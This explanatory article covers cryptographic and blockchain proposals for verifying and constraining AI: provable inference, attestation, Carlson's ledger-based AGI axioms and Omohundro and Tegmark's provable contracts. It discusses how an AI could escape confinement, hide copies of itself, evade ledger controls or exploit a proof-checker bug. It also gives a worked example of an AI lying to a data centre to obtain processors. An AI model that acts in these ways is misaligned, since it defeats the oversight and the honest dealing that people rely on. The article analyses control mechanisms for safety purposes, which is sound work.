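# Cryptographically self-securing AI: proposals to make AI systems verifiable with blockchain-style cryptography

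## What the proposals aim at and the cryptography they borrow

Most people use large AI models over the internet. They type a prompt, a company's computers run the model on it (a step called inference), and text comes back. Nothing in the text shows which model wrote it. The company could have used a cheaper model than the one it advertises, a routing service between the user and the company could have made the same swap, or an attacker could have changed the text in transit. According to *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a research post from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, users currently cannot check for any of this, and judging by the quality of the answer is unreliable.

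*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the models a provider might substitute for the one a customer chose: a smaller model from the same family (8 billion parameters where the customer paid for 70 billion), a copy of the right model with its numbers rounded to save memory, a retrained variant, or a model from another family. A provider may also make the switch by accident. Outside testers can find a substitute hard to spot because, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes, they typically see only a fixed public interface and have to check after the fact, with no control over the provider's logs.

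"Cryptographically self-securing AI" is a loose name for a family of proposals to replace trust in the company that built or runs an AI with evidence that outsiders should be able to check. The evidence may be a mathematical proof, a signature from a piece of hardware, or an entry in a record that no single party controls. The proposals have no founding paper or shared roadmap. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* attributes part of the slow progress in AI verification to a lack of shared vision. More than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss the subject in May 2026. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), their talks included secure processors, zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else), rerunning computations, and measuring the power that chips draw.

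### Four different guarantees

Someone who depends on an AI system might want assurance on any of four points:

1. Which program ran?
2. Where did the program come from: who trained it, on what data and by what procedure?
3. What is the program permitted to do?
4. Is what it does good?

Research has gone furthest on verifying which program ran. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, surveyed zero-knowledge proofs in machine learning and found that most of the work addressed this question, while training and data preparation were comparatively neglected. A program's origin is harder to establish because it involves many steps, from gathering and cleaning data to training and testing. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, sketch how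 a proof for each step could link to the next, so that a user could trace an answer back to a particular training procedure and dataset. They knew of nobody who had built the whole chain.

Permission has less to do with the model than with the systems around it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes a future in which DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety, and data-centre chips would execute only certified programs. Such limits can hold regardless of the model's internals, as long as nobody finds a way around them.

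Good conduct is different to guarantee because it still lacks a specification, meaning an exact statement of the property that the system must satisfy. We can say exactly what it means for particular weights to have run or for a spending limit to apply, but nobody has an exact statement of "gives sound medical advice" or "does not deceive". Every case discussed below fits somewhere on the list of four, and it is easy to mistake a guarantee on one point for a guarantee on another.

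### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Nearly all the proposals rest on hash functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of the text "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the data or find two inputs with the same hash, although such pairs must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs. Finding a pair by brute force would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. At its 2015 speed, the entire Bitcoin network would have needed some 36 trillion years to make that many.

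A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint for a model. Models differ mostly in their weights, the learned numbers that, with the program that runs them, determine a model's output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. If a developer publishes the 64-character hash of the weights, anyone who later obtains the file can hash it again and see whether even one number has changed. But several leading developers keep their weights secret, so their customers never get the file and cannot check it this way.

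Commitments are a first step around this. A commitment is a short string that fixes some data, so that nobody can change them later unnoticed, and it can keep the data secret as well. Balan and colleagues give the two properties their usual names. A commitment is binding if its maker cannot open it to a different value, and hiding if it reveals nothing about what is inside. A simple recipe takes the data $m$ and a long random string $r$ and publishes

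$$c = H(m, r),$$

where $H$ is a hash function. To open the commitment, its maker reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute $c$. The random string matters when outsiders could guess the data. Had a developer committed to a test result by hashing the bare word "pass" or "fail", a rival could simply hash both words and compare. A provider that has committed to its weights can open the commitment to a regulator. It can also leave the commitment sealed and prove to each customer that an answer agrees with it, though that takes a zero-knowledge proof.

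A digital signature ties data to whoever holds a particular key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes how the sender hashes a message, transforms the hash with the private key and attaches the result, and how the receiver uses the public key to check that the result matches the message. A successful check shows that the message is unaltered and that someone with the private key signed it. Cryptographers normally also require that an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot sign a new one.

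An AI provider could sign every answer with the note "model X wrote this". The provider could not disown the note later, but the signature would still be valid if the note were false. Signed photographs are a close parallel. Some cameras now sign each picture as they take it, but Balan and colleagues explain that the signature stops matching once somebody crops the picture or applies a filter. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the viewer has to trust the software. Keys can also leak, and attackers often avoid the encryption by targeting the message before the sender encrypts it or after the receiver decrypts it. For this reason, Stanford University warns that cryptography alone does not guarantee security.

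### Checking one log entry in a million

A Merkle tree extends the fingerprint from a single file to a large collection of records. Suppose an AI company keeps a log of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries, one for each test it has run on its models. It hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Repeating the pairing halves the number of hashes each time, so one hash remains after 20 rounds. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the log, and the company publishes it.

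A customer can check one entry using the entry itself, the root and 20 other hashes, starting with those of the neighbouring entry and the neighbouring pair and continuing up the tree. The customer hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes and hashes again, then repeats this step with each remaining hash. The final result should match the root. In SHA-256 the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and doubling the log to two million entries adds just one more hash. A company that altered the entry and still wanted the path to end at the published root would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is not feasible. One root therefore acts as a snapshot of the whole log, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes it. The log software Trillian also signs each root, so an operator caught changing the record cannot deny it.

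Suppose that entry 700,000 reads "the model passed its biosecurity test on 3 March". The 20 hashes show that this sentence was in the log when the company published the root, but they would check out even if nobody had run the test. The same problem arises on the web, where browsers recognise websites by certificates and a system named Certificate Transparency keeps public Merkle logs of the certificates that authorities issue. If a log deletes an entry, auditors can produce irrefutable evidence of it, according to *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017). People can also search the logs for suspicious certificates that an authority may have wrongly issued, but the logs don't conclusively prove misconduct.

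The company can also cheat by keeping two logs and showing the root of one to its customers and the root of the other to a regulator. To rule that out, everybody has to see the same root.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and the oracle problem

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that agree on each addition, so that no single party can rewrite it. Each block in the record contains the hash of the previous block. If someone changes an old entry, its block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Hiding the change means recomputing every later block. On a single machine this would be a weak defence, because the owner could recompute them all.

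The main protection is consensus, the procedure by which the computers agree on the next block. In Bitcoin, they race to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, and the winner adds the block. A forger would have to redo all that computation faster than everyone else was adding to it. Other blockchains, including Ethereum, the best-known one for running programs, require participants to put down a deposit and confiscate it from those who break the rules. According to Stanford University's summary, Ethereum accepts what two-thirds of the participants have validated, though participants actually count in proportion to their deposits. The record is therefore reliable only if no coalition controls too large a share of the computing power or deposits. Dylan Yaga of the US standards agency NIST makes the same point in Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain*: "You do need trust,"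 though "not a trusted third party, like a bank."

Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, that run automatically and can hold and release money. Nobody can reverse what a contract has done, and one contract can call another. The computers in the network each run the contract's code and compare results, so nobody has to trust any one machine to run it honestly. For instance, a customer could pay for AI answers through a contract that keeps the money until certain conditions are met.

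A contract that insures a farmer against drought needs a rainfall figure, which somebody outside the blockchain has to send. Engineers call such a supplier an oracle. Consensus ensures that all the computers agree on which figure arrived, but a blockchain cannot itself check whether that figure, or any other data about the outside world, is true. This limitation is called the oracle problem. The false log entry raised the same problem, but here a payment depends on the data. A contract that released funds to any AI system labeled "safe" would depend entirely on whoever attached the label.

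Suppose instead that the contract should pay only if a particular model produced the answer. Running the model again inside the contract would settle this in principle, but it is impractical. Many computers repeat every step of a contract, so even modest calculations take a lot of computing in total, and a large language model needs specialised chips to run at all. The repeated runs might also disagree, because AI chips can return slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, a difficulty that came up at the *AViD Workshop 2026*. Consensus requires every computer to get the same result. The contract therefore needs a short proof that someone else's computation came out as claimed, which every computer in the network can check with little computation.

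Blockchain companies wanted such proofs for ordinary payments before anyone applied them to large language models. Their systems execute thousands of transactions away from the main chain and then submit one proof for the whole batch, so nobody else has to repeat the work. This gave cryptographers a commercial use for short proofs, and some of the same people now work on AI. The team behind Anthropic's research post includes people with ties to StarkWare and Succinct, two companies that build proof systems for blockchains. Three of the seven researchers behind *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) work at Offchain Labs, another blockchain company. In that paper, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues observe that a customer of a hosted model is in much the same position as the contract, because rerunning a large model at home is infeasible. Baser, Sadeghi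 and colleagues (2026) describe the service's task as convincing the client that it ran the model correctly, without the client running it again.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and zkSNARKs

The prover produces a proof and the verifier checks it. A zero-knowledge proof shows the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben shows Ann one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours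 differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. It is complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier. It is sound, meaning that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability, which Ben can make as small as he likes by playing more rounds. It is zero-knowledge, meaning that Ben learns nothing except that the statement is true.

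The statements that matter for AI are about computations. Scaramuzza and colleagues start from a simple one, a citizen who wants to show that her income falls below the limit for a benefit without disclosing the income. The check becomes a circuit $C$, a long series of additions and multiplications, with public input $x$ (the limit), a secret input $w$ (the income) and a public output $y$ (eligible or not). The citizen proves that she knows some $w$ for which $C(x, w) = y$. A hosted AI model fits the same mould. Let $c$ be the provider's published commitment to its weights, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer and $M$ the program that runs the model, with any random choices fixed. The provider then proves that it knows weights $w$ and a random string $r$ such that

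$$H(w, r) = c \quad \text{and} \quad M(w, x) = y.$$

The customer sees $c$, $x$ and $y$ but not $w$. Attaching such a proof to a model's answer is called provable inference. Neural networks also contain steps other than addition and multiplication, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For these steps, the prover can show that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table.

Many systems use polynomials to keep the check short, even for a computation with billions of operations. The prover encodes the full record of the computation as polynomials and commits to them, and the rules of the computation become equations that the polynomials must satisfy. The verifier then tests the equations at a random point. If the prover broke a rule anywhere, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree $n$ can agree at no more than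 $n$ points. With a degree of about a million and $2^{128}$ points to choose from, a prover that broke a rule passes the test with a probability of roughly 1 in $2^{108}$. The test depends on the commitment, which forces the prover to settle on the polynomials before the point is known.

Ben had to be present to make his random choices, which would be impractical for a service with millions of customers. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes the need for him. The prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the hash as the verifier's random challenge. The hash can replace Ben's coin flips because nobody can steer a good hash function towards a convenient value. The result is a single file that anyone can check at any time. The standard security argument depends on the hash function being an ideal source of randomness, which no real function quite is.

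A proof with all these features is a zkSNARK, or "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means short and quick to check. "Non-interactive" means that no messages go back and forth. An "argument" is slightly weaker than a "proof" because its soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, so it usually depends on certain mathematical problems being hard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that AI helped to find an attack on the signature scheme HAWK, so this assumption now deserves more scrutiny. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must possess the secret. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference between knowing a secret and proving that it exists. Anyone can prove that two different 257-bit strings share a SHA-256 hash, because there are twice as many such strings as hashes, but this proof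 doesn't provide an actual pair.

The Ethereum Foundation's *zkSNARKs in a nutshell* (2016) calls succinctness a much more remarkable property than zero-knowledge. The two are independent, and many systems are zero-knowledge without being succinct. An online book by eth-act on proofs for Ethereum calls the "zk" in "zkEVM" technically imprecise, because zkEVMs really offer succinctness. The lack of zero-knowledge hardly matters for a blockchain whose transactions are already public, but a developer who wants to keep model weights secret needs both properties.

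Some zkSNARKs need a setup in which people generate public parameters from random numbers and then destroy the numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Usually a group shares the job, and one honest member is enough to prevent forgery. The larger drawback is the computation needed to produce a proof. FlashProve, the prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

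Soundness concerns whether the committed model computed the output, not whether the output is right. The Stanford review shows a picture of a cat altered with carefully designed noise. People still see a cat, but an image classifier labels it guacamole. If the classifier's owner attached a zkSNARK to that answer, the proof would correctly pass, because the committed model did compute "guacamole" from that image.

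### Attestation

Hardware offers a way to avoid the computation needed to generate proofs. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields a program from the machine's owner. The chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read. When a program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash. This signed statement of which program the chip is running is called an attestation. A remote customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one they expected. If the hash covers the model's weights as well as the code, the customer has evidence of which model is answering.

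The chip only has to hash and sign, so nobody needs to turn the model into equations. But the customer has to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, including how they protect their keys, and has to hope that nobody with physical access has broken into the hardware. An attestation, like a zkSNARK, can also be accurate even when the program it describes is harmful.

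## A blockchain as the governor of general AI: Carlson's 2019 proposal

A proof or an attestation can show which program ran, but neither stops a harmful program from running. Kristen Carlson proposed using a blockchain to prevent this in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019). In the paper, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that surpasses human intelligence. Carlson worried that an AGI able to rewrite its own code might improve so fast that it turned against people within a fraction of a second, before anyone noticed. Carlson therefore wanted people to write the rules in advance, as smart contracts that run at machine speed on a ledger that nobody can rewrite.

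In 2016, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had argued that AI safety and cryptoeconomics, the design of rules and incentives for blockchains, share the basic problem of how to regulate a complex and very smart system with a simple, dumb one that is hard to change once it exists. A superintelligent AI told to cure cancer might conclude that the surest method is to kill everyone. People search for loopholes in a blockchain's rules in much the same way. An attacker had just drained a large part of the money in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, through a loophole in code that worked as written but not as its programmers had intended.

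Buterin noted that a rescue was possible only because The DAO's rules put a long delay on every action, and he considered such delays an underappreciated safeguard. They are hard to reconcile with Carlson's plan, in which contracts have to keep up with generations of AGI that replace one another in fractions of a second, leaving nobody time to notice a loophole.

### From pathways to axioms

Carlson started from lists by Roman Yampolskiy, Alexey Turchin and Nick Bostrom of ways in which AI could become dangerous. Some begin with people, such as a hacker who poses as an authorised programmer, a commander who gives military robots a mistaken order, a criminal who builds an intelligent virus, or a state that uses AI to run a totalitarian regime. In others, the AI itself escapes confinement and hides copies of itself in the cloud, persuades people that they cannot do without it, or improves itself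 until it controls all resources. Bostrom's examples include goals that go wrong when an AI takes them literally, such as "make us smile".

For each pathway, Carlson looked for methods that would block it or make it less likely, and continued until the methods covered most of the pathways. The paper calls the twelve resulting methods "axioms", but they are closer to design requirements and leave much of the engineering open.

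| Axiom | Its job |
|---|---|
| Market licence | Keeps dangerous technology from people and AIs that have not agreed to the owners' terms |
| Ethics on the ledger | Makes an AI's basic values visible and stops anyone from altering, forging or deleting them |
| Morality on the ledger | Rules out force and fraud, so that all dealings are voluntary |
| Behaviour control structure | Puts these values at the root of the AI's decisions, so that its actions follow from them |
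| Unique component codes | Identify each piece of hardware and software, so that people can restrict it or trace a fault to it |
| Configuration item | Checks a component's settings, reports errors and can shut the component down |
| Secure identity | Exposes impostors, such as an AI posing as a military commander |
| Smart contracts | Enforce agreements with AIs that act too fast for people to supervise |
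| Decentralised applications | Run key software modules on many computers, so that nobody controls them alone |
| Audit trail | Records the use of each component |
| Social ostracism | Cuts off an offender's resources through petitions on the ledger |
| Game theory | Rewards AIs for cooperating and for sharing what they know truthfully |

Carlson uses "ethics" to mean whatever basic values an agent acts on, even honour among thieves, and "morality" to mean the rule that every exchange must be voluntary. Carlson prefers this rule to goals such as maximising pleasure, because such goals are vague and let some people decide what is best for others. An AI that followed the rule could not force people to smile. But Carlson admits that the rule does not deal with an AI persuasive enough to talk people into almost anything, and that police and military robots would need a modified version.

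Carlson's proposal depends heavily on the AI's behaviour control structure. Ideally, the AI would derive every action logically from stated values, so that people could see how the values shape its behaviour. Large language models are not built that way, and nobody can identify the weights that forbid fraud. A ledger could preserve a written code of ethics and a hash of the model's weights without providing any evidence that the model follows the code.

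Carlson tested whether each axiom was necessary by asking what would fail without it. Without component codes, for example, people could not specify which component to restrict, and the audit trail would have nothing to refer to. This is a reasonable case for including each axiom, but it does not show that the twelve are sufficient. Carlson calls the set "necessary and sufficient" but concedes that a formal proof may be impossible and that extensive simulations may have to take its place. The February 2019 version had eleven axioms. The June version added game theory and raised the possibility that well-designed incentives could replace most of the others.

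### Licences, records, separation and shutdown

If somebody discovered an algorithm that let an AI reprogram itself, its owners would, under Carlson's scheme, put it on a permissioned ledger, which admits only approved users. A smart contract might release it only if the applicant had a satisfactory safety-testing record and two-thirds of a group of signatories agreed. As signatories, Carlson suggests the 1,273 AI workers who had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for beneficial AI. Permission to use the algorithm could be separate from permission to modify it. Carlson favours private licences over state control, arguing that markets usually find solutions faster and that officials may serve special interests. Licences would slow some research, but Carlson accepts this because an AGI could gain control of nuclear and biological weapons.

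The audit trail would record each use of such a component, so that investigators could find unauthorised users and faulty parts. Carlson also suggests a special token for renting servers. The token would not work for customers who did not comply with safety agreements, and it could flag exponentially growing requests for computing power. Carlson's description of a ledger as a "hack-free" audit trail is too strong, given the risks of a powerful coalition and false entries.

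Carlson would keep key components separate, much as no one person should hold all the nuclear launch codes. Carlson applies the same idea to the risk of a singleton, a single AI that dominates everyone else, which the axioms alone do not seem to prevent. The technology for each new generation of AGI would stay locked until many AGIs of the current generation agreed to release it. Carlson thinks a rogue successor is far less likely with, say, 500 AGIs checking one another than with only one.

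That depends on how independent the AGIs' faults are. Suppose a release needs approval from two-thirds of the 500 AGIs, and each has a 10% chance of being rogue. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least 334 are rogue is below 1 in $10^{200}$. If all 500 are copies of one model and share its faults, the chance is 10%. Carlson also assumes that the AGIs already share humanity's values, which the scheme was supposed to bring about. In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) returned to the handover between generations and proposed reducing its hazards with interactive proofs, which work by question and answer, like Ben's game with the two balls.

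Shutdown would work through the configuration items. Each would have to be able to switch its component off, or refuse to start it, if any party to a contract on the ledger detected a violation. The proposal models this on cell division, in which a cell stops at a series of checkpoints and continues only after passing a test at each one. Likewise, an AI's progress would halt by default until it met the safety criteria. This is a sensible feature because a checkpoint that requires a pass can still stop the AI when a violation goes undetected, although someone still has to set the test.

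### One violation, step by step

A company might, for example, use an AI to rent computers. The AI uses a licensed planning module, and the licence has one clause limiting the AI to 1,000 rented processors and another forbidding it to deceive anyone. The AI already has 500 processors. To get 400 more ahead of other customers, it falsely tells a data centre that a hospital needs them for emergency work.

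1. The module's owners write the contract before the AI starts work. The processor limit is easy to state. For the other clause, **the owners must decide** what counts as deception, for instance whether the AI may bluff about the highest price it will pay.
2. The AI requests the processors. The contract checks its identity, its licence and its new total of 900. All are in order, so the rental goes through and the ledger records it. Nobody has to make a judgement here.
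3. An employee of the data centre phones the hospital and learns that it ordered nothing. The false statement was in an email, which the contract never received. **The employee must decide** whether it was a lie or a mix-up, and whether to report it.
4. The data centre reports a violation to the contract. If one report is enough, any party could shut the AI down with a false accusation. If the contract requires a vote, **the voters must decide** whom to believe.
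5. The contract withdraws the licence, and the configuration item switches the planning module off. This step is automatic.
6. A petition on the ledger asks other companies to stop supplying the AI. **Each company must decide** whether to join, unless it has already instructed its own contracts to follow the petition.

A contract could enforce the processor limit by itself if every rental went through the ledger, but someone would have to judge whether the AI had broken the ban on deception. That judgment might take days, even if the shutdown took milliseconds. The owners could appoint another AI as the judge, but they would have to trust that AI. Windfall Trust's *Regulating AGI* envisages provable contracts, a generalisation of smart contracts, but these too would need exact terms.

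### Leaving the ledger

Carlson's contracts can constrain an AI only while it needs something the ledger controls. In an online discussion of the general idea that blockchains could restrain a hostile AI, one participant objected that the AI could move to an ordinary rented server, which would run the same code several orders of magnitude faster. The idea's proposer replied that such a copy could do very little because everything else in this imagined future would be on a blockchain, and compared it to a brilliant computer with no internet connection. Others answered that the computer might persuade someone to connect it, and that almost all ordinary hardware is online anyway. Some communication would also have to happen outside the blockchain, because the computers that maintain it have to send each other ordinary messages.

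Carlson's partial answer is to build configuration items into every significant device and algorithm so that they would not work with an unlicensed AI. Nearly every manufacturer in the world would have to cooperate, because the AI could use the machines of any that did not. Carlson also concedes that there may be no solution once the means of doing harm are available. A contract cannot recall a dangerous model's weights after somebody has published them.

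People might also keep trading with an AI they distrust. The idea's defender had hoped that people would become suspicious of anyone who bought too much of a blockchain's currency and would refuse to sell. Another participant replied that plenty of people disapprove of how Jeff Bezos spends his money and still shop at Amazon. An AI with something valuable to offer could accumulate a lot through small trades, a risk Carlson also acknowledges. Each trade would count as moral under a rule that forbids only force and fraud. Blockchains may even help such an AI, because software can hold cryptocurrency without passing a bank's identity checks, and some AI agents already do.

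Another difficulty is that an AI may lose to an unsafe rival if the safety rules make it slower or less effective. Nobody in the discussion had a reply to this. Carlson instead predicts that groups without smart contracts will fall behind, because smart contracts will make agreements so cheap to enforce. That is plausible for licences and payments, which take little computation, but much less plausible for running the AI's own modules on a blockchain.

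### The evidence since 2019

Neulinger, Sparer and colleagues (2025), in *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?*, reviewed research on using blockchains to keep AI in line with human values. On 28 May 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work on blockchain, AI and ethics, and got 7,110 records. Filtering by language, keywords and publication type left 219. Twenty-two students screened these down to 64, and the researchers kept 46 for analysis. They sorted the issues into three levels: the technology, its use in fields such as healthcare, and its effects on society.

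Several of the 46 studies bear on who should judge a violation. One proposes that people vote on the rules for AI, with an identity check to keep AIs from voting. Others propose writing Kant's moral philosophy into smart contracts because it consists of strict rules. The review cautions that such code may not handle real moral dilemmas, that it can be unclear who is liable when a contract executes wrongly, and that errors on a ledger are hard to correct.

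Some of the studies had produced working software. One team built a system for managing organ donations on a private version of Ethereum and compared its privacy and security with those of existing systems. Another connected a group of cooperating programs to Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain. The review describes no test of whether a ledger can restrain a capable AI. Neulinger and colleagues write that their framework "demonstrates" that blockchain can substantially improve the robustness and ethical compliance of AI systems, but the framework is a scheme for classifying papers and cannot demonstrate that. They also report that only a few of the studies proposed any way to measure whether a blockchain makes an AI better aligned.

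## Provable contracts: Omohundro and Tegmark's proposal

Most of Carlson's contracts act after somebody has reported a violation. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, the founder of Beneficial AI Research, instead propose requiring the AI to show beforehand that it is complying. Dangerous machines would refuse any request without a mathematical proof that it obeys the rules. To cheat, an AI would have to prove a false theorem, which is impossible however intelligent the AI is.

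People would write the specification. An AI would then write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. This combination is called proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A small program called the proof checker would check the proof line by line, and tamper-resistant hardware would run the AI's program only if the checker accepted the proof. The AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker. The hardware has to check each program only once, because it can store the result.

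Most of these programs would be ordinary code, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to prove much about. Networks would discover useful methods, and AI would rewrite them as code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the more of its knowledge it can write out this way. If the conjecture is false, verified programs will be weaker than the networks they replace, and companies will be reluctant to switch. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that verified tools would not be a competitive substitute for generally capable AI.

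### From smart contracts to provable contracts

In his later essay for Windfall Trust, Omohundro describes a provable contract as a list of constraints in a formal language. A participant proposes an action and attaches a proof that it satisfies the constraints, and the contract carries out the action if and only if the proof is valid. A smart contract has to spell out what happens in every situation, but the people who write a provable contract need not foresee each action. For example, a data centre's contract could admit any program that provably never sends data out of the building.

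Provable contracts can run on a blockchain or on secure hardware, so they can govern physical devices as well as money. *Provably safe systems* proposes AI chips that stop working without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could cut off. It also proposes programs with an expiry date and chips that work only in certain places. "Metacontracts" would govern changes to other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure for amendments.

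### A DNA synthesiser with a lock

For a few thousand dollars, anyone can buy a machine that builds DNA from a typed sequence. In a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Omohundro sketched how a provable contract could stop such a machine from making smallpox. It might work as follows:

1. A public body reviews sequences and signs the safe ones with its private key. Researchers who need a new sequence apply to a committee.
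2. An AI writes the synthesiser's control program and proves that it never starts on a sequence without a valid signature for that exact sequence.
3. The manufacturer runs the proof through a checker and installs the program in a secure chip, along with the public body's public key.
4. A user submits a sequence and its signature. The machine stays off unless the two match.
5. If somebody tries to open the chip, sensors detect it and the chip erases the secret keys that the machine needs to operate. Engineers call this zeroisation.

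In this simple contract, the signature serves as the user's proof. The machine needs no knowledge of biology because the public body has already judged the danger.

### Theorems and assumptions

Step 2 contains the theorem. Let $pk$ be the public key. For every sequence $s$, if the program starts to synthesise $s$, then it has received some signature $\sigma$ such that

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, s, \sigma) = 1.$$

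The theorem covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. But the theorem is only about a program, and it protects people from smallpox only if several assumptions hold.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a signature | Someone steals the private key or finds a mathematical attack |
| The chip runs the program as written | Someone exploits a hardware flaw or hides a backdoor during manufacture |
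| The sensors detect every intrusion | An attacker uses a method that the designers did not consider |
| The signed sequences are harmless | The reviewers make a mistake |
| Nobody can use another machine | An older synthesiser has no lock |

Cryptographers usually cannot prove that forgery is hard. Omohundro explains that they instead adopt an axiom that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. He would treat some assumptions from physics the same way, and he accepts that a false axiom can invalidate every guarantee that depends on it.

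The Rowhammer attack shows how hardware can undermine the guarantee that a correct proof provides. By reading certain memory cells repeatedly, a program can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. Proofs about software normally assume that bits change only when a program writes to them. Omohundro proposes modelling the chip's electrical behaviour too, and having AI rewrite software so that it provably avoids the memory access patterns that cause these flips. This would deal with Rowhammer, but people would then have to trust the electrical model.

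*Provably safe systems* goes too far in describing violations of a provable contract as physically impossible, because its list of unsolved problems includes a formal theory of hardware, a formal model of tamper detection and sensors that nobody can fool.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only route to safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a statement that holds in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the system fail, and a powerful AI may find it. The mathematics is right, but the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, so a safe system could have a proof too long for anyone to find. The theorem also applies only to the system as the axioms describe it.

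### Finding a proof and checking it

Proofs are harder to find than to check, just as working out that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes most people a while but checking it takes one multiplication. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a good checker takes time proportional to the proof's length. A blind search for a 100-bit proof would face $2^{100}$ candidates, but splitting the problem into two 50-bit halves would leave only $2^{50} + 2^{50} = 2^{51}$. Finding a good split takes insight, which Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to supply.

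Checking a proof is mechanical, so the program that does it can be short. *Provably safe systems* mentions a checker written in 300 lines of Python, and Omohundro's essay mentions another of 708 lines. People could therefore use a proof from an untrusted AI running on an untrusted computer in a hostile country. If the proof is very long, the AI can compress it into a short certificate with the methods behind zkSNARKs, so that even a small chip could check it.

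In 2023 Omohundro and Tegmark admitted that AI could not yet write such proofs reliably, but it now can in mathematics. Much of the work uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted over a sign error.

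*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem runs to 13 million lines. Reading it at one line per second would take five months without a break. Computers are much faster. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new checker gets through Lean's entire main library in about 100 seconds.

The published figures for software are older and lower. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI could prove existing programs correct in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year before. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof from a specification, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Given the progress in mathematics since then, current models can probably do better.

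The proposal also assumes that the proof checker works correctly. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug.

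De Moura, who created Lean, still recommends independent checkers, because it took two different bugs to let the false proof through. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts their value and knows of no case where one caught an error the main checker had missed. Lean has since gained a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and there could still be bugs in the compiler that turns the checker into machine code. For this reason there is a second version in another programming language, which is unlikely to be affected by the same bugs.

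These are good defences, but provable contracts would make the checker an unusually attractive target. If many devices shared one checker, a single bug could let an AI bypass the checks on all of them.

### Why "harm" is harder than a theorem

The Collatz conjecture fits in a sentence, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Epoch AI can use any open problem in its Lean benchmark as long as somebody can state it formally. Mathematics has many such problems, which helps explain why AI could advance so quickly there.

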